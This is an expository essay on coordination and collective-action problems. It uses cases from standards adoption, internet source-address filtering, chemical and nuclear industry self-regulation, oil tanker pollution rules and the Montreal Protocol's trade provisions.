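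The economists Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner showed in *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation* (1985) that companies may stay with an old standard even when they all prefer a new one. They called this "excess inertia". It can happen when companies are unsure of one another's preferences, so they all wait. If they know that they all prefer the new standard, they switch, because the first can count on the rest to follow.

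In a simple example, two companies use an old standard. Each company's gain from a joint switch ranges from −10 to 10, with every value equally likely, and only that company knows its own figure. A company that switches alone loses 6, and one left behind on the old standard loses 2. Each can switch now or wait to see whether the other does.

Once one company has switched, the other will follow if the joint switch is worth more to it than −2. If a company would gain *g* from the joint switch and the other is keen enough to go first, the company loses nothing by waiting. Going first makes a difference only when the other would not lead. The company then gains *g* if the other follows and loses 6 if it refuses. In equilibrium, only companies with a gain of at least 6 go first. There is then a 40 percent chance that the other company would follow but not lead (a gain between −2 and 6) and a 40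 percent chance that it would refuse (a gain below −2), so a company with a gain of exactly 6 breaks even by leading.

Two companies that would each gain 5 by switching therefore don't switch. In this example, that happens in 36 percent of the cases where both would benefit. The companies can solve the problem by talking, since neither has a reason to hide that it would gain. Talking helps less when one would gain and the other would lose.

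A slow transition makes going first even less attractive. In *Installed Base and Compatibility*, Farrell and Saloner (1986) find that when users must switch gradually, early switchers bear a disproportionate share of the burden of temporary incompatibility. They also describe the opposite mistake, "excess momentum", in which a new standard takes over too readily and strands users of the old one. The southern railroads kept the period of incompatibility very short by converting over two days.

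Researchers disagree about how often industries get stuck in this way, and the best-known example is the QWERTY keyboard. In 1985 the economic historian Paul David argued that typists had stayed with QWERTY, even though August Dvorak's later layout was faster, because typists learned the layout that employers owned and employers bought the layout that typists knew. In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied that the evidence for Dvorak's layout was poor. Dvorak seemed to have been involved in the most favourable tests, and a later government study found no advantage in retraining typists. They also argued that if a standard causes a large enough loss, someone can profit by ending it. QWERTY is therefore weak evidence that industries get stuck with a much worse standard, though it does not refute Farrell and Saloner's argument that they can. Puffert finds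 that the history of railway gauge partly supports both sides. Early accidents shaped the outcome, and many engineers today would prefer a somewhat wider track, but profit-seeking railroads did remove most of the costly incompatibility.

### Choosing whose standard to use

Parties that all want a common standard may still disagree over which one to adopt, a case of conflicted coordination. The political scientist Stephen Krasner made this point about states in *Global Communications and National Power* (1991). For example, countries need to divide up radio frequencies to avoid jamming one another's signals, but many divisions would prevent interference, and each favours different countries. Krasner argued that power usually determines which option is chosen. A strong state can decide who takes part, move first and leave the others to adapt, or use threats and rewards to change the payoffs.

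The Pennsylvania Railroad and other trunk systems limited the wheel widths they would accept on through shipments, which pushed smaller lines towards the trunk lines' gauge. Canadian legislators forced Canada's Great Western to use a gauge of 5 feet 6 inches, although it had planned to match its American partners. When the Great Western later added a third rail at 4 feet 8.5 inches, two American railroads paid a substantial share of the cost. President Lincoln chose 5 feet for the first transcontinental railroad, but the Midwestern lines and their eastern allies successfully lobbied Congress to specify 4 feet 8.5 inches.

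A government or a dominant company can shorten this kind of dispute by picking a standard, but it can also pick one that divides the network, as the Canadian rule did.

### Two rules for the internet

The engineers who write the internet's technical standards have produced one that almost everyone follows and another that many networks have ignored for 25 years.

Almost everyone follows TCP/IP, the set of protocols that computers use to address, send and reassemble data. The US Defense Department, which ran the internet's main forerunner, the ARPANET, told its sites to switch to TCP/IP by January 1, 1983. Computers that kept to the old protocol lost their connection to the rest. The department could not require other networks to switch, but they had their own reason to, because TCP/IP let them reach everyone who already used it. From 1990, the US government required federal agencies to buy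 equipment that supported a rival family of protocols, called OSI. TCP/IP kept spreading, and the government dropped the requirement in 1995.

The neglected rule concerns forged addresses. Every packet of data carries its sender's address, but a computer can easily write in a false one. An attacker can send small requests to many public servers and give the victim's address as the sender's, so that the servers send much larger replies to the victim. This can knock the victim offline, and the victim cannot easily tell where the requests came from.

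The operator of the network where a forged packet starts is in the best position to stop it. The operator knows which addresses belong to its customers and can discard outgoing packets that carry any other source address. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the internet's technical standards, recommended this filtering in 2000 in a document known as BCP 38.

A network that installs the filter pays for the staff time, risks blocking legitimate customers who connect through more than one provider, and gets almost nothing in return. *Network Hygiene, Incentives, and Regulation* (Luckie, Beverly and colleagues, 2019) explains that the filter protects other networks and their customers, while the network that installs it can still receive forged traffic from everywhere else. In 2019 the internet had roughly 65,000 independently run networks. If one network's filter cost $1,000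 a year and prevented $100,000 of damage spread evenly across all of them, that network would get back about $1.50.

This is a prisoner's dilemma with tens of thousands of players, and repeated play, the usual remedy, hardly helps. Victims have trouble tracing an attack to the network that let it out, so they cannot retaliate by withholding cooperation from that network.

### How many networks filter

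The main long-running source of evidence is the *Spoofer* project, run by CAIDA, an internet research center at the University of California San Diego. Volunteers install a program that sends packets with forged source addresses to the project's servers. If the packets arrive, the volunteer's network is not filtering them.

Luckie and colleagues found that, in the year to August 2019, about a quarter of the tested networks let forged packets out of at least one part of their address space. For direct connections, the share of address blocks with no filtering had fallen from 18.3 to 14.9 percent since similar tests in May 2006, but the share of networks with at least one unfiltered block had risen from 20.4 to 30.5 percent. They concluded that filtering had not generally improved.

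*Source Address Validation Deployment Status* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the latest figures, from January 2026 measurements that combined volunteers' tests with remote ones. The measurements covered filters on outgoing traffic, which BCP 38 recommends, and filters on incoming traffic falsely labelled as coming from inside the network. IPv4 and IPv6 are the older and newer systems of internet addresses.

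| Networks tested | Filter consistently | Mixed results | No filtering found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outgoing, IPv4 | 11.0% | 3.2% | 85.8% |
| Outgoing, IPv6 | 80.5% | 6.7% | 12.9% |
| Incoming, IPv4 | 3.9% | 29.6% | 66.6% |
| Incoming, IPv6 | 4.4% | 15.1% | 80.5% |

The two outgoing figures are so far apart that the testing methods probably explain much of the difference. One of the remote methods for IPv4 bounces packets off misconfigured devices and can identify only networks that fail to filter. If no packet comes back, the network may be filtering, or it may have no such device. The IPv6 figure relies on volunteers, who are probably more interested in security than most people. The true rate for outgoing traffic is probably between 11 and 80 percent, and the 11 percent figure does not show that the rate has fallen since 2019.

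Network operators have tried to solve the problem with a voluntary pledge called MANRS (Mutually Agreed Norms for Routing Security), which the Internet Society, a nonprofit organisation, helped to launch in 2014. By August 2019, 159 of the 205 MANRS members had promised to filter forged traffic. Luckie and colleagues found no evidence that the promise made a difference. In the tests most likely to have been run by ordinary visitors to a network, 25 percent of member networks let forged packets out, compared with 22 percent of networks in general.

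The 2026 figures look better for MANRS, with 37.5 percent of member networks consistently filtering outgoing traffic, compared with 10.1 percent of other networks. Wang and colleagues caution that this does not show that membership causes filtering. Operators who already filter may be more willing to join. More than half of the member networks still showed no filtering, and members make up only 1.6 percent of the networks on the internet. Even if joining accounted for the whole difference, MANRS would have raised the overall rate by less than half a percentage point.

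Publicity has had a modest effect. The Spoofer team sent 1,877 private emails to networks that failed its tests, but they had no measurable effect on outgoing filtering. In April 2018 the team began posting monthly lists of failing networks to operators' mailing lists, and the number of networks it saw fix the problem rose from 10.6 to 21.5 a month. In Brazil, the share of failing networks that fixed the problem within a year rose from 21 to 31 percent, though a national training program also helped there.

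The lists have not led every network to fix the problem. CAIDA's *Spoofer Report for NANOG for Sep 2025* (2025), which covers the United States and Canada, found no new fixes that month, and CAIDA's *Spoofer Report for NANOG for Mar 2026* (2026) found six. One of the six was by ACS-Internet, which had first failed a test in September 2016, nine and a half years earlier.

### The same filter in the other direction

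Technical difficulty does not seem to explain the slow progress, since Comcast and AT&T, which run some of the largest and most complex networks, have installed outgoing filters throughout. The Spoofer project's emails allow a more direct test of incentives, because some of them concerned incoming filters, which use a similar technique but protect the network that installs them. When the team stopped its private emails in December 2018, fixes to outgoing filtering continued at the same rate, while fixes to incoming filtering dropped to about one a month. Operators seem to have acted on warnings when doing so protected their own networks. The evidence is thin, since the team saw only 87 incoming fixes in all, and they picked up again in April 2019 for no reason the team could identify.

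Incoming filters are nevertheless rare, as the 2026 figures show, so a good incentive does not guarantee that a rule will spread. Operators may not know that they are exposed, or may lack the time and skill to maintain a filter. Many also believe they have filters everywhere when an equipment upgrade has left a gap. Information and training can help with these problems, but they do much less to spread outgoing filters, because even an operator who understands them has little to gain from installing one.

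Luckie and colleagues consider several ways to change that. Courts could hold networks liable for attacks that start on them, but victims would have to trace the attack and prove the harm, and US law generally does not hold networks responsible for traffic that passes through them. Governments could refuse to buy from networks that do not filter. Luckie and colleagues heard that a US program for approving cloud services had planned such a requirement until cloud providers, many of which also sell protection against the attacks, objected that it was "too hard to implement".

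Luckie and colleagues most favour having manufacturers turn filtering on by default in the equipment they sell. An operator who did nothing would then comply, and a regulator would have to deal with a small number of manufacturers instead of tens of thousands of networks. Equipment standards for ships have the same advantage. Manufacturers have little reason to make the change unprompted, so the researchers suggest that the US government require it of its own suppliers, hoping the setting would spread to equipment sold to everyone else.

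## Self-regulation in the chemical and nuclear industries

Chemical companies and nuclear operators have a reason to police others in their industry, because an accident at one company can hurt its competitors if the public and the government blame the whole industry. By contrast, a network operator that doesn't filter forged addresses mostly harms strangers. The chemical and nuclear industries each promised to police themselves after a disaster of their own, with very different results.

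### The chemical industry after Bhopal

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. It also damaged the reputation of chemical companies that had nothing to do with the plant. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) cites polls in which favorable opinion of the US chemical industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. Apart from those who lived within a few miles of a plant, people did not distinguish one chemical company from another.

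King and Lenox call the industry's shared reputation a "reputational" commons. It resembles a fishing ground that any boat can use and deplete. A company that makes its plants safer pays the full cost, but the whole industry shares the improvement in reputation.

Suppose new equipment costs a company $1 million and prevents $20 million in damage to the industry's reputation, which companies would bear in proportion to their sales. A company with 10 percent of the industry's sales avoids $2 million in damage, so it will install the equipment whatever the others do. A company with 1 percent avoids only $200,000, so it won't, even if everyone else has. The small companies are therefore in a prisoner's dilemma, but the large one will act without an enforcer. King and Lenox make a similar argument about Du Pont, which had so much at stake that it would gain by joining a safety program even if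 other companies were free-riding (enjoying the better reputation without paying for it).

The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main US trade association, launched its safety program, Responsible Care, in 1989, four years after the Canadian industry started it. Every member had to adopt ten principles and six codes, which together contained more than a hundred management practices. The codes covered pollution, accidents, workers' health, transport, customers' use of chemicals and relations with neighbors, but they set no targets for results. The pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying how much, so a company could comply by using less paper in its offices.

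Enforcement was light. A member of the association's board described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the assessment. The association's policy was to expel companies that persistently ignored the program, but it had never expelled one by the time King and Lenox wrote. Antitrust law often limits the penalties that competitors can agree to impose on one another.

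### What happened to emissions

A program like Responsible Care can suffer from adverse selection, in which the worst performers are the most eager to join because membership makes them look like everybody else. It can also suffer from moral hazard, in which companies do less than they promised because nobody checks. Its supporters hoped that peer pressure, new values and shared know-how would be enough to prevent both problems.

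King and Lenox tested both views with data on 3,606 US chemical facilities, owned by about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of the companies belonged to the program in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but they owned about a third of the facilities. The emissions data came from mandatory reports to the US Environmental Protection Agency. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its danger, based on how large an accidental release must be to require emergency action. That threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so they gave arsenic 5,000 times the weight. They then estimated what a facility of a given size would normally emit in each part of the industry, and scored every facility by how far it was above or below that level.

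Members tended to be dirtier than other companies in the same line of business, as adverse selection would predict. They also tended to be larger, better known and more specialized in chemicals, so they had more to lose from the industry's bad reputation.

After the program began, members reduced their emissions more slowly than comparable non-members. Non-members' yearly rate of reduction was about 11 percentage points higher in 1990–1996 than in 1987–1989, while members' rate was only about 2 points higher.

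King and Lenox say the evidence that members did worse is weak. When they controlled for fixed differences between companies, the gap in relative emissions was no longer statistically significant. That test relies on the small number of companies that joined or left during the period, so it could easily miss a real effect. The difference between the two periods remained significant under the same controls. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully at the start, which would have made them look dirtier than they were. The data give no sign that membership helped, though they do not prove that it slowed companies' progress.

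The industry as a whole cut its weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade. Lenox attributed the progress mainly to public pressure and more efficient production, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have helped by drawing attention to companies outside it, but they did not test this.

### Later studies and outside certification

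Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, reached a harsher conclusion with data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. Companies that join a program may differ from those that don't in ways that also affect pollution, so they used instrumental variables, which are factors that influence a company's decision to join but should not otherwise affect its plants' pollution. They estimated that membership raised a plant's weighted pollution by 15.9 percent compared with similar plants owned by non-members. Plants in the sample were reducing pollution by about 4 percent a year, so the increase equals roughly four years of lost progress.

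The same two economists found a better result for accidents in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013), a study of 2,963 plants over the same years. Li and Khanna, in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, list it among the studies in which self-regulation improved members' performance. The two findings are compatible because members had more reason of their own to follow the safety codes than the pollution code. An accident can injure a company's own workers, wreck its plant and make the news, whereas routine emissions do little immediate harm to the company.

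Responsible Care may also have protected the industry's reputation. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that accidents at one chemical company did more harm to the others after a major crisis, and less after the industry set up its program. A company can benefit from this protection without improving its own plants, or even without joining. Nash points out in a chapter published by the National Academies that non-members enjoy many of the collective benefits of a trade association's work.

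The association later replaced the codes with a new management system and, from 2005, required members to be certified by outside auditors. If the problem had been a lack of checking, certification should have helped. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) compared 821 plants inside and outside the program from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect of certification on average. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities over the same period. The second result is less conclusive because accidents are rare, which makes a modest improvement hard to detect.

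An auditor can confirm that a company has a system for reducing pollution even if its pollution has not fallen, which may explain the disappointing results. King is more optimistic in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, citing a federal report that says King's work with Lenox helped Responsible Care "achieve its promise". The certification studies provide little evidence that Responsible Care did so.

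### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

In 1979 a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission called for strict government standards and also told the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence." Two months later, the companies that ran US nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994) gave the first in-depth account of the change that followed. The title fits the companies' position, because a second accident at any plant could have turned the public and the government against all of them.

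In *Changing Business as Usual* (2011), the US commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill examined INPO as a possible model for offshore drilling. At the time, INPO sent a team of about 20 people to inspect each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years. A third of the team were permanent staff, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other companies' plants for that inspection alone. Each inspection took five or six weeks, including two at the plant. Inspectors studied maintenance, training and how managers dealt with past mistakes, and they watched control-room crews handle simulated emergencies.

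INPO graded each plant from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year, INPO's president gathered the chief executives of all 26 companies in a private room and showed them every plant's grade. About 40 percent of plants had a 1, another 40 to 50 percent had a 2, and 10 to 15 percent had a 3 or 4. The chief executive of a plant with a 4 had to explain the result on the spot. A 5 meant a shutdown, but INPO had not given one since the late 1980s. At the dinner for all the guests, INPO announced only the plants with a 1.

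Plants with poorer grades also pay higher premiums to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which the companies own jointly and which insures their plants against damage. A company that left INPO would have to show the insurer that it had equivalent oversight. No company had ever left, and *Changing Business as Usual* predicts that the insurer's board would quickly discuss canceling the coverage of any that did.

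The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors and can close them, backs up INPO. INPO keeps its reports confidential so that plant staff will speak frankly. However, if a company fails to report a violation of federal rules, INPO must make sure that the NRC finds out, according to INPO's own account in the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026). INPO can also take its complaints to a company's board of directors and, if that fails, suspend the company's membership.

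The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania showed how INPO and the NRC could work together. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported serious safety problems there, including employees asleep on the job. The response from the owner, Philadelphia Electric, did not satisfy them, so INPO followed up with more inspections, meetings and letters. INPO's concerns eventually prompted the NRC to order a shutdown. When the company submitted a restart plan, a panel convened by INPO condemned the plan, and in 1988 several top executives lost their jobs. The industry took INPO much more seriously after that.

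### How much INPO improved safety

US nuclear plants run far better than they did in the 1980s. *Changing Business as Usual* reports fewer emergency shutdowns and a sixfold fall in what it calls "collective radiation accident rates". According to INPO, the median plant at the end of 2024 could produce more than 93 percent of its maximum output over the year. But emergency shutdowns became more frequent in late 2023 and early 2024, after two years at record lows, and INPO says its goal of halving serious events from their 2021 level is proving difficult to meet.

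Nobody can say with confidence how much of the long-term improvement INPO caused. Every US operator joined, so researchers can't compare members with non-members, as King and Lenox did. Plants also had a commercial reason to improve. An INPO executive told Camacho (2026, *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*) that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million. Camacho also cites a 1998 MIT study that modeled INPO's influence and credited it with fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. These are useful signs of good management, but a plant can run for years without a shutdown and still be at risk of a rare, severe accident.

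The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has accused INPO of not inspecting some plants rigorously enough and has questioned whether an organization funded by the industry can be impartial. These criticisms are hard for outsiders to judge because INPO's reports are confidential.

### Why the results differed

The evidence for INPO is still more encouraging than the evidence for Responsible Care, and several differences between the programs could explain why.

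| | Responsible Care | INPO |
|---|---|---|
| Does one company's accident hurt the rest? | Yes, through public opinion | Yes, through public opinion, tighter regulation and shared liability |
| Number of companies | 130 to 160 members among about 1,500 companies in the 1990s | Every US operator: 26 in 2011 and 22 in 2025 |
| Can others see a breach? | Companies assessed themselves, with outside certification from 2005 | Peers inspect each plant about every two years and follow its data in between |
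| Power to expel | On paper, but unused in the program's first decade | INPO can suspend a member, which would put its insurance in doubt |
| Regulator in reserve | Environmental agencies enforced the law, but not the codes | The NRC can shut down a plant |

Companies in each industry had a shared reputation to protect, so reputation alone cannot explain the difference. But nuclear companies were more closely tied to one another. Under the Price-Anderson Act, a federal law on nuclear liability, reactor owners help pay for one another's accidents if the damage is large enough.

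Nuclear self-regulation also benefited from having few operators, who hardly competed. Ellis, a former head of INPO, points out that they mostly served separate regions, used nearly identical technology and had no trade secrets to protect. A company therefore gave away little by letting another operator's engineers into its control room. Chemical companies sell different products in the same markets and have more trade secrets to protect. The oil spill commission expected similar trouble in offshore drilling, where companies use more varied technology and might worry about inspectors seeing it.

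INPO could also single out the offender, because a bad grade, a higher insurance premium or a call to the regulator hurts only that company. In a simple repeated game, by contrast, companies punish a breach by dropping their own good behavior, which would be absurd in reactor safety.

The two cases differ in too many ways to show which difference mattered most. But the disappointing results of certification suggest that checking is not enough if little happens to a company that performs badly. *Changing Business as Usual* judges Responsible Care more favorably and credits its success to pressure from executives at leading firms. The emissions studies do not support this view, although peer pressure may have helped prevent accidents. The evidence better supports King's later conclusion that effective programs use pressure from advocacy groups or the threat of government regulation to discipline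 their members, and that they also need impartial checks.

### Whether INPO could work without the state

Devanney, who blogs about nuclear power, presents INPO as proof that an industry can regulate itself better than the government can. No law or executive order created INPO, and Devanney considers its inspectors far more competent than the NRC's. This view has some support. Ho Nieh, who chairs the NRC, told Camacho that INPO's process is "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". INPO can also match industry salaries, which a government agency usually can't, and borrow engineers who run similar plants.

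The government nevertheless supplies much of the pressure that makes companies listen to these inspectors. Devanney attributes INPO's creation to the Price-Anderson Act, through which Congress had made the companies one another's insurers. INPO spent years pressing for changes at Peach Bottom, but the NRC ordered the shutdown. King and Lenox quote Rees's description of the NRC as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". They also report that INPO had twice chosen to show the NRC its assessment of a plant, and that one of these cases ended in a shutdown.

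A regulator doesn't have to act often to have this effect. Suppose a company could save $5 million by neglecting maintenance, but a forced shutdown would cost it $200 million. Neglect would lose money on average if it raised the chance of a shutdown by more than 2.5 percentage points. The fact that the NRC rarely intervenes is therefore poor evidence that INPO could manage without it.

Some of the companies that run nuclear reactors also produce coal ash, so the power industry's handling of the ash is a useful comparison. After political opposition blocked state and federal rules on coal ash, the Environmental Protection Agency stepped back and power companies followed their own voluntary plan. In 2008 an earthen dam in eastern Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of ash. A single failure does not prove that the plan was useless, but power companies' success with the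 Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) evidently did not carry over to a hazard that no regulator oversaw.

A new group of nuclear companies may provide a better test. Camacho reported in April 2026 that only one of the nine companies in a federal pilot program for advanced reactors had joined INPO's program for reactor suppliers. Several of the others said they might join later. An adviser to one of them, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit fully to INPO's framework without knowing how the NRC would oversee small commercial reactors. Many new developers are years away from generating electricity, so their hesitation may not last. But INPO has never had to recruit companies that did not share the experience of Three Mile Island, and some of the new developers may doubt that an accident at a conventional plant would ruin their business.

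The NRC plans to inspect power plants less often, and Nieh has defended the plan by citing the industry's strong safety culture. If the culture depends partly on the NRC's willingness to step in, fewer inspections could weaken that culture.

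## The oil tanker rules and the ozone treaty

American nuclear operators listen to their own inspectors partly because a federal agency can close their plants. No agency has that kind of power over all oil tankers, which spend most of their time at sea and sail under the flags of many countries. Governments have tried since 1954 to stop tanker crews from dumping oil. Tanker owners widely broke one of the resulting rules, but almost all of them obeyed another that covered the same ships in the same years.

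The oil comes from ordinary deliveries. After a tanker unloads, about 300 tons of oil still cling to its tank walls on an average voyage. Crews used to fill some of the empty tanks with seawater to keep the ship stable, and wash out the others with more seawater. The cheapest way to get rid of the oily mixture was to pump it overboard. By the 1970s, tankers were putting an estimated million tons of oil into the sea this way each year. Mitchell (1995), in *International Regulation of Intentional Discharges of Oil into the Ocean*, puts intentional discharges at twice the amount spilled in accidents.

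Among countries, this is a prisoner's dilemma. Each wants clean beaches, but each would rather have other countries' shipping industries pay for them.

### Limiting the oil

The first kind of rule limited how much oil a ship could discharge. Governments agreed on the strictest limit in 1969, and it took effect in 1978. It allowed a tanker to release at most one fifteen-thousandth of its cargo capacity on each return voyage, or 5 tons for a ship that carries 75,000. Crews could come close to meeting this limit without new equipment by collecting the oily water in one tank, letting the oil float to the top, draining the water from underneath and loading the next cargo onto what was left.

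Most tankers did not keep to the limit on oil discharges. *Regime Design Matters* (Mitchell 1994) cites oil company surveys from 1972 to 1977, after the limit was agreed but before it became law. Tankers owned by oil companies cut their discharges sharply but still released about three times the future limit. Independent tankers, which made up two-thirds of the fleet, released about thirty times the limit. The surveys ended before the limit took effect, but later evidence also points to frequent violations. A National Academy of Sciences study in 1981 assumed that half the world's tankers were breaking the limit, and another in 1989 assumed that 15 to 20 percent were.

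The difference between the two kinds of owner matches their financial incentives. An oil company that kept the waste oil on board could save almost $15,000 per trip because it owned the oil. Independent owners carried other people's oil, and their customers paid them for the amount they loaded rather than the amount they delivered, so they gained nothing by saving it.

Penalties did little to change this. A patrol plane that spots an oil slick often can't tell which ship left it. A tanker that arrived to load oil with perfectly clean tanks had almost certainly broken the limit, but only inspectors in oil-exporting countries could notice. Those countries had little interest in the problem, and a port that inspected tankers risked losing business to a neighboring port that didn't. The country where a ship was registered was responsible for prosecuting violations on the high seas, but a strict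 country would have driven away shipowners and their registration fees.

Shipowners had little to fear even when governments caught their ships. From 1983 to 1990, governments convicted and fined fewer than a third of the violators they detected in coastal waters, and the average fine never exceeded $7,000. Getting caught therefore cost a shipowner at most about $2,300 on average, and many ships were never caught.

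### Changing the ships

In the 1970s the United States pushed for a different kind of rule, one specifying the equipment a tanker must have. Segregated ballast tanks hold only seawater, so the ballast never touches oil. Crude oil washing cleans the cargo tanks with oil instead of seawater while the ship unloads, so the residue goes ashore with the rest of the cargo. MARPOL, a treaty that governments negotiated in 1973 and revised in 1978, required one or both systems, depending on the ship's age. Mitchell checked the records of large tankers in the fleet at the end of 1991.

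| When the tanker was built | Required equipment | Tankers that had it |
|---|---|---|
| 1979 or earlier | Either system | 94% |
| 1980 to 1982 | Segregated ballast tanks | 98% |
| After 1982 | Both systems | 98% |

Few people would have predicted this. Governments had adopted the discharge limits unanimously, but several major shipping and shipbuilding countries had opposed the equipment rules. Segregated tanks added about $5 million to the price of a tanker and $1,500 to the cost of each voyage, and brought the owner no financial benefit. One analyst predicted in 1978 that compliance would be "negligible".

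Crude oil washing increased the amount of cargo a ship could carry and reduced repairs, and many oil companies installed the equipment before they had to. The figures for it are therefore weaker evidence of the rule's effect than they seem. Segregated tanks are a better test, since owners had no other reason to buy them.

An owner who wanted to break this rule would have needed a shipyard to build the illegal tanker, a classification society (a private body that certifies the condition of ships) to approve it, and an insurer to cover it. All three would have known about the violation before the ship sailed. A Shell official told Mitchell that tankers "cannot get insurance without certification, and can't get certification without compliance."

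Ports also checked compliance. An inspector in any port can see whether a tanker has segregated tanks, whereas a tanker that makes ten trips a year for thirty years has 300 chances to discharge too much oil. MARPOL also allowed ports to detain a ship that lacked the equipment, which cost the owner several thousand dollars a day. Fourteen European maritime authorities agreed in 1982 to inspect a quarter of the ships entering their ports. They all checked tankers' pollution certificates, although several of their governments had voted against segregated tanks. These checks cost little extra because officials were already boarding ships to check safety.

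Few countries ever detained a tanker. They rarely needed to, because an owner who risked detention in a few large oil-importing countries could lose access to the most lucrative markets. Mitchell doubts that the United States could have achieved the same result alone. It accounted for less than a fifth of world oil imports, so owners could have equipped enough tankers to serve American ports and left the rest as they were.

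*Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019) describes the equipment rule as a coordination problem. As more ports refuse unequipped tankers, an owner gains more by installing the equipment, and also knows that competitors are paying for it. Shipowners still faced outside enforcement from ports and insurers, but the ports and insurers didn't need an enforcer themselves because they lost little by turning away an unequipped tanker.

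The equipment rule cost more than the discharge limits would have if crews had obeyed them, and Mitchell concedes that the cost may have exceeded the benefit. The rule also didn't end illegal dumping. A later OECD report cites an estimate that ships' routine illegal discharges still released more than eight times as much oil each year as the *Exxon Valdez* accident.

### Trade under the Montreal Protocol

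The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, changed countries' incentives through trade. The ozone layer shields people from ultraviolet radiation that causes skin cancer. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, air conditioners and aerosols, were destroying it. A country that kept using CFCs while others gave them up would still get most of the benefit of the others' efforts. It might even gain business, because CFC production could move there from countries that had restricted it. Economists call this problem trade leakage.

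*Article 4*, the ozone treaty's original trade clause as reproduced by the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), required members to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from non-members within a year of the treaty's start. A ban on products containing them, such as refrigerators, was to follow. Members could exempt a non-member that obeyed the treaty's limits and reported its data, so the bans applied to free-riders rather than to all non-members. UNEP's amended text also bans exports to non-members and now covers HFCs, which replaced CFCs in many products and are powerful greenhouse gases.

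The economist Scott Barrett devotes a chapter of *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) to what he calls "tipping treaties", which become more attractive to join as membership grows. Under the Montreal Protocol, each new member shrank the market open to non-members.

### Finding the tipping point

Suppose there are ten identical countries. Phasing out CFCs costs a country 5 and gives every country, including itself, a benefit of 2, so a country that does it ends up 3 worse off. Each country also earns 1 from trade in refrigerators and similar goods with each of the other nine.

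If trade is unrestricted, a country earns 9 from it whether or not it joins the treaty. Staying out is always better by 3, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. If all ten countries stay out, each gets 9. If they all join, each gets 20 from the protected ozone layer and 9 from trade, minus the cost of 5, for a total of 24. But any one of them could then get 27 by leaving.

Now suppose that members trade only with members, and non-members only with non-members. If *k* other countries have joined, a country that joins has *k* trading partners, while a country that stays out has 9 − *k*. The payoffs are:

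- joining: 2(*k* + 1) − 5 + *k* = 3*k* − 3
- staying out: 2*k* + (9 − *k*) = *k* + 9

Joining is better when 3*k* − 3 > *k* + 9, that is, when *k* > 6.

| Other members (*k*) | Join, free trade | Stay out, free trade | Join, restricted trade | Stay out, restricted trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 9 | −3 | 9 |
| 3 | 12 | 15 | 6 | 12 |
| 6 | 18 | 21 | 15 | 15 |
| 7 | 20 | 23 | 18 | 16 |
| 9 | 24 | 27 | 24 | 18 |

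With six other members, a country does equally well in or out of the treaty, and with seven or more it does better by joining. If a country left a treaty with ten members, its payoff would drop from 24 to 18. The trade rule has turned the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, in which full membership is an equilibrium. Having no members is also an equilibrium, because the first country to join would lose its trade with everyone else.

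The rule has this effect only if enough trade is at stake. If each trading partner were worth 0.3 instead of 1, a country that stayed out while the other nine joined would lose 2.7 in trade but save the net cost of 3, so it would still be in a prisoner's dilemma.

Even when the rule works, countries need a way to get past the tipping point. A country that thinks each of the others is as likely to stay out as to join expects 4.5 other members, so it stays out too. The treaty can solve this by taking effect only after a minimum number of countries have ratified it. If the minimum is eight, a country can ratify early without risk, because it has no obligations until seven others have joined, and by then it is better off inside. Barrett and Dannenberg argue that the Montreal Protocol's minimum membership served this purpose.

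They also tested the idea in the laboratory. In one version of their game, a single player's vote was enough to link trade to contributions to a common good. In the other, the link took effect only if a majority voted for it, which was enough to reach the tipping point. Groups were more likely to create the link when one vote was enough, but they were then less likely to cooperate. Overall, players earned more when the link needed a majority.

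A country could still join the treaty, keep its trading partners and secretly go on making CFCs. *International Cooperation and the International Commons* (Barrett, 1999) points out that joining can be a coordination game while cutting pollution remains a prisoner's dilemma. But a penalty large enough to make countries join will also deter members from cheating, provided the others are willing to use it. When Russia threatened not to comply, the other members hinted that they would restrict its trade, and Barrett reports that the trade threat worked.

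### What the method requires

The countries or companies that keep the rule can change a prisoner's dilemma in this way only if they control something the others need. Tanker owners need insurance and access to ports. Countries outside the Montreal Protocol needed chemicals and customers for their refrigerators. If outsiders can get the same thing from one another, as in the example, there must be enough members to make staying outside unattractive.

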